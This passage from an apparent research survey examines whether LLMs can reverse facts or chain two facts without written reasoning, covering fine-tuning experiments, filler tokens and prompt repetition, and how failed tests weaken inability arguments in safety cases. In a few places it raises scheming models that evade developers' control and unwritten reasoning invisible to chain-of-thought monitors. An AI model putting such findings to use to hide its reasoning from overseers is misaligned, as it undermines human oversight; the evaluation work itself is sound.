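- They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents.
- They tried prompt tuning, which trains a set of input vectors and leaves the model's weights alone.
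- They rewrote the task as instructions about which answer to give to which question. Llama models scored above 80% in the trained order and below 7% in the other.

None of this produced a reversal. In a positive control that put the fact in the prompt, however, GPT-3 models of every size could reverse it, scoring between 96.67% and 100%. The models therefore understood the question and could do the logic.

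The team also tested whether the models gave Daphne Barrington's name a higher probability than a random name. A model that had learned a weak link from the film to her should do so, even if her name was never its top answer. The team ran 12 comparisons across the four model sizes and found no significant difference in any of them. This makes the failure much stronger evidence that the link was missing, because many kinds of poor elicitation would stop a model from giving the right name but still leave that name with a higher probability.

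Evidence from real facts was less clear-cut. GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. (A caption in the same paper gives 28%.) For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues warned that a slightly different prompt might do better, and that GPT-4's training might have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

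The team acknowledged that a negative result is hard to prove, since there could always be a setting they hadn't tried. They had indeed missed one, since all their attempts kept the usual training objective, in which a model predicts each word from the words before it, and none presented the tested facts in reverse order. More attempts of this kind would barely have lowered the probability that the setup itself was at fault (*s* in the earlier formula).

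### Training changes that removed the failure

The usual explanation is based on the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from text that contains A. The reverse question requires predicting A from B, which training on that sentence does not directly reinforce.

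Several groups have studied changes to training aimed at the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a modified fine-tuning objective called BICO. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a method that hides parts of a passage and trains the model to restore them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual objective and added statements that seem to carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice".

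| Change to training | What the model had to reverse | Standard training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text (Golovneva and colleagues) | Pairs of made-up code names | 0% | 100% |
| Reversed text (Golovneva and colleagues) | Invented biographies, all details given | 0% | 99% |
| Reversed text in pretraining (Golovneva and colleagues) | Real parents and celebrities | 0.9% | 3.6% |
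| BICO (*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*) | Names and descriptions | 0% | about 70% |
| Hidden words (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Invented celebrities | near 0% | 45% |
| Added identity statements (Ma and colleagues) | Invented married couples | 0% | about 50% |

How well the remedies work depends on how they are applied and tested. When Golovneva and colleagues reversed the order of all words, including those inside names, accuracy on five-word names was 2% instead of 100%. Their biography model could identify a person from a full set of details but not from a birth date alone. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gain on real celebrities was small in absolute terms.

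The identity statements are the most interesting case, because Ma and colleagues achieved their result without training on the reversed facts. They also proved why the statements help in a simplified one-layer network. After training only on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, the network gives every candidate the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. Adding the identity statements makes the right answer score higher than the others. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and training tends towards those that are simplest in a particular mathematical sense. When the weights must also fit the identity statements, the simplest solution links Bob back to Alice.

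In a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token (the unit of text a model processes) and 10% when names were three tokens long. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. The version that worked also gave the model practice at answering "Alice" to a question about a wife, which was some help with the reverse direction.

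Coda-Forno and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether such methods elicit an ability or teach something new. Their models saw many facts in both directions, which should have taught them that the relations were reversible, yet standard training still left Gemma-3 4B near 0%. The method with hidden words raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities, and BERT, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. But if training never required the model to predict the name that the reverse question would ask for, both fell to 0%. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries, with no sign of a simple operation that turned one into the other. (The team's probe could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible.)

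The changed training looks more like teaching than elicitation, because it seems to have stored each reverse fact separately rather than uncovered a general ability to reverse facts. The original finding was therefore right about models trained in the usual way on facts that appear in one order, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that no language model could do better.

A developer could use this in an inability argument, but would have to show that the relevant facts appear in the training data in only one order, which is very hard for a dataset the size of the internet. The developer would also have to make the argument again if the training objective changed.

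The 2026 experiments suggest that the reversal curse persists under standard training in small models such as Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.2-1B, but they didn't include that year's leading models. Asking a leading model about famous people wouldn't show whether it has the same limitation, because widely reported facts usually appear in both orders in its training data. Even the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is probably no longer useful, since papers on the reversal curse now include the answer. A fair test would require fine-tuning the model on invented facts stated in only one order, then checking both its answers and the probabilities it assigns to the correct names.

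## Two-hop questions about invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who had helped discover the reversal curse, reported what looked like a second limitation of the same kind. They taught language models pairs of invented facts, putting each fact in a separate document, and found that the models could not combine the facts without writing out the intermediate step (chain of thought, or CoT). They tried several ways of getting the models to succeed, and none worked. But a later experiment by the same team showed that one of these models could do two-hop reasoning without CoT.

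### The experiment

The facts are about characters in a fictional saga. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asks where Russ's spouse was born. Hay is the bridge entity, the link between the two facts, and the question doesn't name her.

The team generated 693 such triplets of person, spouse and birthplace. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. These examples gave the models practice at answering two-hop questions. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. Each item appeared in 30 paraphrases, because the chatbot experiments had shown that varied wording matters a lot. That made 68,580 training items, 13,500 of which were two-hop questions with an immediate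 answer.

The models also had help at test time from 20 solved examples in the prompt. The team restricted Llama and Qwen to the possible answers, so a habit of writing out their steps couldn't make them fail.

Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could use CoT. Without CoT, all four scored at chance.

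For Llama and Qwen, the team could also measure test loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. Throughout training, the loss on the right answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions. As with the name probabilities in the reversal-curse experiments, this makes it unlikely that the models had the answer but failed to express it.

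### Two repairs that failed

An LLM processes text through a sequence of layers. To answer immediately, it has to look up Russ's spouse in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If training stored Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model would identify Hay as the spouse too late to look up the birthplace.

But facts being stored in the wrong order can't explain a complete failure. If training stores each fact at a random depth, about half the pairs will be in a usable order, so the model should get about 50% of the questions right. The team also tested this explanation by forcing the model to store the facts in the correct order of layers, and it still couldn't answer the questions.

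For the second repair, they tried to train the model to think of Hay on the way to the answer. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = usual loss + *c* × bridge loss

The bridge loss is high when the network's internal activity doesn't represent the bridge entity, and *c* sets the weight of this loss. In the "logit lens" version, the internal activity had to produce "Hay" when decoded as if it were the network's final output. In the "embed lens" version, it had to resemble the network's input vector for "Hay". The team tried a range of values for *c* and kept the best, 0.01 for logit lens and 0.1 for embed lens.

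Neither version helped. The bridge loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the held-out ones, so the models had learned to retrieve the right spouse only for people they had been trained on. Because the repair failed at the first hop, it could not show whether a model that did retrieve Hay would go on to name her birthplace. The team also pointed out that the extra term rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity, not for using it to look something up.

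### Setups in which the models succeeded

Llama 3 8B answered some held-out questions correctly when the team put both facts in the same training document ("Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing."). This may not have required reasoning at test time, because training on text where "Showing" follows "Russ" teaches the model to associate the two directly. Accuracy held up when the team inserted details about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts, dropped when they inserted facts about three other couples, and fell to chance with ten other couples.

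Llama also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts among facts about ten other couples. No training document could have linked Russ to Showing in this case, but the model didn't have to recall anything from training either. This kind of success can be fragile, since Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that LLMs tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting premises. When they trained a small three-layer network on such problems, it guessed at random for a long time and then abruptly reached 100%, so a test before the jump would have recorded a failure. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen for only one pass through the data in the original experiment, so a late jump is conceivable there too, although the loss showed no sign of one.

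The most important success came from an experiment the team added later, which combined an invented fact with a real one. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The team then asked it a two-hop question: who created Nadia's favourite language? They made 17 datasets like this, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 kinds of question.

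The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without CoT, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none in the fully invented version. It could hardly succeed without knowing the real fact, so this is about 30% of the questions for which it knew both facts. The loss was also well below that for shuffled answers. Shortcuts are hard to imagine here, because no pretraining document mentions Nadia. A surname could give a hint in some datasets (Virtanen is a Finnish name, and one of the team's examples has her born in Finland), but nothing about her name suggests Scala.

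Testers rarely know in advance that a model has the ability they are testing for, but Llama 3 8B is known to sometimes chain two facts without writing out the steps. It still failed the fully invented test completely, so the test's miss rate for this one model was close to 1.

### How the conclusion changed

The 2024 version of the paper concluded that LLMs "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". Balesni and colleagues suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation. They also cautiously inferred that a model that only pretended to share its developers' goals would be less likely to escape their control. This was close to the n-hop argument for inability from a month earlier.

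The team supported the claim by testing nine leading models on real facts. Without CoT, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories, but with CoT they had some success in most. The team guessed that the successes without CoT came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining.

By November 2025, the team had replaced "curse" in the title with "lessons", and the paper now described LLMs as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They kept the original results, including the failures on invented facts, but moved the tests on real facts to an appendix and expanded them to 19 models. The experiment with one invented and one real fact changed the conclusion. Every earlier attempt to make the models combine facts from separate documents had varied the demonstrations, the layers or the loss, but the models had always learned both facts through fine-tuning.

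The original failure showed only that four models from 2024 could not combine two facts they had learned separately through fine-tuning, even after practising on hundreds of similar pairs. So if a company fine-tuned a similar model on one document describing which commands a log records and another describing who reads that log, the model would probably have trouble combining the two facts without writing out its reasoning. But a scheming model would get most of its useful facts from pretraining or from the prompt, and the failure is poor evidence about how well models combine those.

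### Why a model can know a fact and be unable to use it

The team's explanation is that the bridge entity has to play two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to Hay as an input. Nothing in the training requires the model's internal representation of Hay to be the same in both cases. CoT avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as input.

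Other researchers have found evidence for this kind of mismatch. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much knowledge a network can store. The results suggest that it must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it can use CoT. According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a network can learn the two facts using unrelated internal features. Adding a trivial task that maps each bridge entity to itself, much like the identity statements that helped with the reversal curse, made composition work in artificial datasets. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the problem in the upper layers, which have mostly learned to turn the bridge entity into an output, even though the lower layers form it correctly. Training the network to reuse the same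 circuits for both hops substantially improved its performance.

The most direct test is in a single-author preprint, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changes to real facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan, and then asked who is the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such two-hop questions. They scored between 51% and 54% on the same questions with the original facts, though some of that may be due to shortcuts.

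To find out what was wrong, Shi recorded the original model's internal state as it read "This is about Japan", and inserted that state into the fine-tuned model at the point where the question refers to the person's country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting the state for an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The fine-tuned model could still do the second hop, but it wasn't representing the person's country as Japan.

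Shi then turned this into a training method by adding a loss term that pulls the model's internal state for "the country of citizenship of [person]" towards its state for "Japan". Without any two-hop questions in the training data, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models scored using their existing knowledge.

This is very close to the second repair that had failed in 2024. Shi retried both older versions, and they still did no better than plain fine-tuning. Those versions trained the model towards the bridge entity as a word to produce or as a raw input, whereas Shi trained it towards the model's own state after reading the word. In 2024, the failed repair looked like evidence that the ability was missing, but a better target might have made the repair work.

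Shi's method doesn't overcome the failure with two invented facts. It needs a bridge entity that the model already understands, and a model that has seen "Hay" only in fine-tuning has no established way of reading the name for the training to copy. The method also has to be applied to each fact separately, so it improves how the model stores that fact and doesn't teach a general skill.

### Training on examples of the reasoning

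Training on more than the 450 triplets used in these experiments might have helped. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used ten thousand examples in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with names like "ReverentDawn", gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010, and built seven tasks that require combining two facts. The table gives the results for the three simplest tasks, in per cent, mostly with Llama 2 13B.

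| | Same birth year? (from two birth years) | Which birth year? (from someone born in the same year) | Same birth year? (through a third person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Facts in separate documents | 50.8 | 5.0 | 50.5 |
| Facts next to each other in training | 51.8 | 6.0 | 52.5 |
| Facts in the prompt | 100 | 100 | 89.3 |
| Separate facts plus reasoning examples | 56 | 7.5 | 59.5 |
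| Trained to write out the facts first | 93.5 | 7.5 | 52.0 |

The reasoning examples hardly helped. Hu and colleagues inferred that the models' weakness was in retrieving the facts, and the last row of the table supports this. In that test the model wrote the relevant facts before answering, so the test serves as a positive control for the others. The model passed this control on the first task, recalling the birth years correctly 89.8% of the time, so its failure to compare the two years without writing is informative. On the other two tasks, the model never wrote the linking fact correctly, which Hu and colleagues connect to the reversal curse. A model that can't retrieve a fact even in writing will also fail to use it silently, so its failures on those two tasks are almost no evidence about unwritten reasoning.

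Placing the facts next to each other made no difference here, although it had helped Llama 3 8B with Russ and Hay. This is probably because the text about Russ linked the subject of the question directly to its answer, whereas the answer in the first birth-year task is "yes" or "no", which the model can't pick up by associating one name with another. This adds to the suspicion that the earlier success with shared documents came partly from a shortcut.

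One task produced a small success. The model learned an invented person's birth year in English and the person's name in another language, then had to give the year when asked in that language. Its accuracy averaged 9.6% across nine languages, compared with 5% by chance, and reached 18% in German.

### Exposure during pretraining

All of these models learned the invented facts at the end of their training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) put invented facts into pretraining instead. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes (such as a birthday and an employer), a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of a person's friend.

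They divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, and each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group. The pretraining text contained plain biographies of everyone, but it included statements that combined two facts only for the exposed group. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

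Without the combined statements, a model that knew 97% of the single facts about the held-out people answered about 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. With the best mixture of statements, it scored 76% on the exposed people it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. It scored at most 2% on the held-out people across all nine mixtures.

The wording of the statements strongly affected accuracy. Ordinary sentences that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend raised accuracy on the exposed group to 54%, while sentences that also named the friend left it at 2%, even though they contain more information. A team that had tried only sentences naming the friend would have reported that exposure to combined facts makes no difference.

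Missing knowledge accounts for some of the failures on the held-out group. With three of the mixtures, the model's recall of single facts about these people fell to between 37% and 48%. But when the team repeated the experiment with a Llama-style network of the same size, recall was 99% with one of those mixtures, and two-hop accuracy was still 1%.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts in pretraining is necessary for this kind of reasoning. But the success on the exposed group may be partly memory, because the pretraining text included combined statements about those same people. The test questions were new only in that they hadn't appeared in fine-tuning. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% even for the exposed group, which also suggests that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable skill. The team interprets the results similarly.

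The word "necessary" is also too strong for what Karmim and colleagues tested. A held-out person's friend was always another held-out person, so neither the subject of the question nor the bridge entity had ever appeared in a combined statement. In the question about Nadia's favourite language, pretraining had included plenty of text about Scala but none about Nadia, and Llama 3 8B could answer some questions of this kind. A familiar bridge entity may therefore be enough. Giving some held-out people friends from the exposed group would test this.

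The models were also tiny, with 124 million to 774 million parameters. The team argues that size wouldn't help, because a larger network would still lack the training signal, but they leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary text could supply it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that GPT-2-style models can learn to chain up to four facts without CoT if they get enough training data. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, and the layers needed grow linearly. A developer with more data and a deeper network could therefore still teach a model at least a few hops this way.

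### Real facts without shortcuts

Real facts avoid the problem of artificial training, since the model learned them in the normal way, but its training data may also have stated the answer directly. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in an older dataset of two-hop questions about celebrities, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a public training corpus.

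Their own dataset has 7,232 questions. To build it, they searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also gave each model versions of the questions with the subject removed, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the birth year of an unnamed person. If a model still answered correctly, they excluded the question for that model, since it could have been guessing. They counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts. Without any of these precautions, the models' average score was about three times as high.

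With the precautions, the best of the 41 models they tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.4%, and GPT-4o, at 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with CoT. On these figures alone, a tester might conclude that the models were barely capable of unwritten two-hop reasoning. But the scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
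| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

Questions whose intermediate answer is a year make up 96% of the dataset, because most of the other kinds failed the document search. The overall score therefore mainly reflects performance on these questions. The Taylor Swift question is of this kind, so it is one of the harder tests of the ability. Questions such as "What is the national anthem of the country where this university is?" have the same number of hops, but these models usually answered them correctly.

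Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because pretraining data often presents facts about them together or in combination. That would fit the findings on exposure. They also looked inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and found that it formed a representation of the bridge entity more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year.

A search of public documents can't rule out every shortcut, because most developers don't publish their training data. OLMo 7B is an exception, so the team could follow it through pretraining and confirm that the subject and answer of a question had never appeared together in its training data. For 110 suitable questions, OLMo gave both single facts correctly at some point in training. It also answered 13 of the two-hop versions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The numbers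 are small, but they are good evidence that even a small model can gain some of this ability from ordinary pretraining.

Testers who use real facts therefore risk spurious success, because they rarely know everything the model has read. Inventing the facts ensures that the model hasn't seen the answer, but testers then have to teach the facts themselves, usually with a few thousand uniform sentences at the end of training. This risks spurious failure, because a model can learn to recite facts taught this way without being able to reason with them. Combining an invented person with a real bridge entity reduces both risks. Spurious failure is still possible, however, since plain fine-tuning in Shi's experiments left even a familiar bridge entity like Japan hard to use.

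An argument that a model lacks an ability should also rest on its scores on the easiest kinds of question rather than its average over a dataset. The claim that a model can't chain two facts without writing out the steps holds only if the model fails on those questions as well as the typical ones. GPT-4o averaged 7.6%, but its 84.5% on questions about countries was enough to refute the claim.

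## Prompts that raise scores without written reasoning

Most of the successes so far came from changing what a model had learned, but changing only the prompt can sometimes improve scores just as much. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. The model was right 20% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 80% of the time when Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Both prompts also included 20 solved examples.

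Leo Gao proposed this question in January 2023 as a hard test of his hypothesis that future models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. The hypothesis looks plausible with the first prompt but wrong with the second.

Researchers call text like the count to 300 "filler tokens". Because the filler is the same for every question, it can't contain a step towards any particular answer, so a no-CoT test can allow it.

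### Why extra text can help

LLMs are usually causal transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. The processing at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If the options of a multiple-choice question come before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. If the whole prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first.

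Filler gives the model more positions in which to compute. At each filler position after the question, the model can use the question to compute part of the answer, and it can then use the results at the position where it produces the answer. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that filler placed before the question couldn't help in this way, because the model has no access to the question at those positions. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tried that placement in *Reading Between the Dots* and found no gain.

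Filler can't replace CoT, though. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back in at the first layer and use the full depth of the network for the next step. Filler adds positions but no layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) states formally that even with a large amount of filler, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ (roughly, those that a wide circuit of fixed depth can solve), whereas a long enough CoT can let it solve problems outside that class. Filler should therefore help most when parts of the work can happen in parallel, such as looking up two numbers before adding them.

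### Repeating the prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent the prompt twice. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they tried both orders (question first and options first), which made 70 tests. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. The gains were larger with the options first, as the explanation above predicts.

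In a task called NameIndex, the model sees a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%. The question comes after the list, so the model processes the names before it sees the question unless the prompt is repeated. Leviathan and colleagues designed the task to show the method at its best, so the gain isn't typical. All the names are in the prompt, so the result is relevant to no-CoT testing in general but only indirectly relevant to whether a model can combine facts it learned in training. Still, a tester who had seen only the first score might well have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

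To check that the extra length wasn't causing the gains, the team padded the prompts with full stops to the same length, and accuracy didn't improve. Repeating the prompt made little difference when they also asked the models to think step by step (five gains, one loss and 22 ties). They expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating the prompt.

Greenblatt noted that the team seems to have turned off the models' reasoning mode without forcing them to answer immediately. Some of the maths benchmark scores may therefore reflect a few written steps. His own experiments, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), were stricter. He made Anthropic's models answer immediately by starting their replies with "Answer:". On arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two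 and 60.4% with ten.

### A negative result that newer models overturned

Filler did not raise scores in the early experiments. Tamera Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that replacing a model's chain of thought with full stops gave no benefit over an immediate answer. Sachan found the same with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023).

Pfau and colleagues showed that the transformer design allows a model to benefit from filler. They trained a tiny 34-million-parameter network on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. The network reached 100% accuracy with filler but failed without it, even after five times as many training steps. In principle, each filler position can add up one pair of strings, and later layers can check whether a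 third string completes the sum.

The network learned to use filler only when its training data included worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. Worked solutions in which each step depended on the last, as in ordinary written reasoning, weren't enough. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they warned against assuming the same of larger models.

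Greenblatt's results justify the warning. He gave a range of models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Problem once, then a count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
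| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9 | 26.1 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

A tester who had tried repetition on GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would have had good reason to drop it, and would then have underestimated GPT-5.2. On the arithmetic problems the contrast is sharper, since repetition lowered GPT-5.1's score by about two points and raised GPT-5.2's by eight. (GPT-4.1 breaks the pattern slightly, with a gain of two points on the competition problems and none on arithmetic.)

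Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably from repetition, gaining almost three points. Anthropic released it in March 2024, and Greenblatt published his results in December 2025. He regretted that researchers had found the effect so long after it first appeared.

A reader suggested that the prompt might raise scores only by signalling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. When he kept the filler and removed the announcement, it scored 50.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the filler tokens rather than the wording.

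An elicitation method can therefore be useless on one generation of models and work on the next, because the model has to be capable of using it. This complicates the safety-case team's suggestion to estimate a test's shortfall from past improvements in elicitation. For filler, an estimate based on data from the GPT-4 era would have been about zero. Testers have to retry failed methods on every new model.

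### Facts recalled from training

Greenblatt's multi-hop questions are closer to out-of-context reasoning than maths problems are, because the model has to recall each fact instead of reading the premises in the prompt. For example, it must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and tried to avoid facts that were likely to have appeared together in training.

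| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions. No model Greenblatt tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions, as one would expect if filler adds positions but no layers.

These figures show how much the n-hop argument depends on the prompt. If 50% accuracy counted as reliable, Gemini 3 Pro would be reliable up to one hop without filler and up to two hops with it.

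Solved examples can have much the same effect as repeating the question. In another set of questions, models had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and a person's age at death. Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with one copy of the question and no examples, and 84.7% with five copies. Adding ten solved examples to the five copies raised the score only to 85.7%. Greenblatt doesn't know why repetition can substitute for examples.

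The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of each reply for the model and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores. He also used only facts from pretraining, which Balesni and colleagues had found easier for models to combine than facts taught by fine-tuning.

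### Expressing the gain as a time horizon

A gain of six percentage points means different things for a weak model and a strong one, so Greenblatt also converted his maths results into time horizons, a measure that METR introduced. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For the no-CoT version, he had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, an American high-school competition.

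He found a fairly sharp threshold of capability above which repetition started to work, and beyond it the gain was roughly constant, at about 0.4 doublings:

horizon with repetition ≈ 2^0.4 × horizon without repetition ≈ 1.3 × horizon without repetition

The gain from filler grew more gradually as models improved, and levelled off at about the same size. A model with a three-minute horizon on a single copy of each problem would have a horizon of about four minutes with several copies. This correction would invalidate a safety argument that requires the horizon to stay under three and a half minutes, but would leave a wide margin for one that requires it to stay under an hour.

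The estimate is rough. The human times are a model's guesses, and Greenblatt left out the weakest models because the dataset had too few problems that take under half a minute. The factor of 1.3 may not apply to other kinds of tasks, since filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large models whose weights are public, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they answered with and without filler.

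| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% to 72% | not reported |
| Add two atomic numbers | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Give a letter from the name of an unnamed capital or element | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations (an easier version for Kimi K2) | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

The team used the logit lens to decode the model's internal state at each filler position into words. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not. A tester who saw only the wrong answer couldn't have known that the model had recalled both facts and failed to add them.

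To check that the model used what was stored at the filler positions, the team took the states from one question's filler and inserted them while the model was answering a second question. The two questions had the same number to add but different facts to recall. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and it ranked first 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore passed on information specific to a particular question.

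Brauer and colleagues used another LLM to interpret the decoded words, and could recover the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the cases the models got right. So someone with access to a network's internals can sometimes read its unwritten reasoning. But the team chose tasks whose intermediate steps are a single number or name, and no model was trying to hide anything.

A gain from filler doesn't prove hidden reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a multiplication test on Qwen3-235B in which filler raised the score even though the filler positions couldn't draw on any earlier text, including the question. Those positions can't have been working on the problem, so the extra text must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. The gain does show that the score without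 filler was below what the model could achieve, which is what matters for someone relying on a failed test.

### Why one null result says little about the method

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi and lists of animals. On Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered multiplication scores the most when the prompt had no solved examples raised them the most when it had five or ten. With ten examples, counting had no effect although other kinds of filler helped, so a tester who tried only counting would have seen no improvement.

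The researchers then gave 13 models the same filler, a count to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is doubtful. Anthropic's interface doesn't let testers start that model's reply, and the researchers warn that this may have affected which responses they counted.

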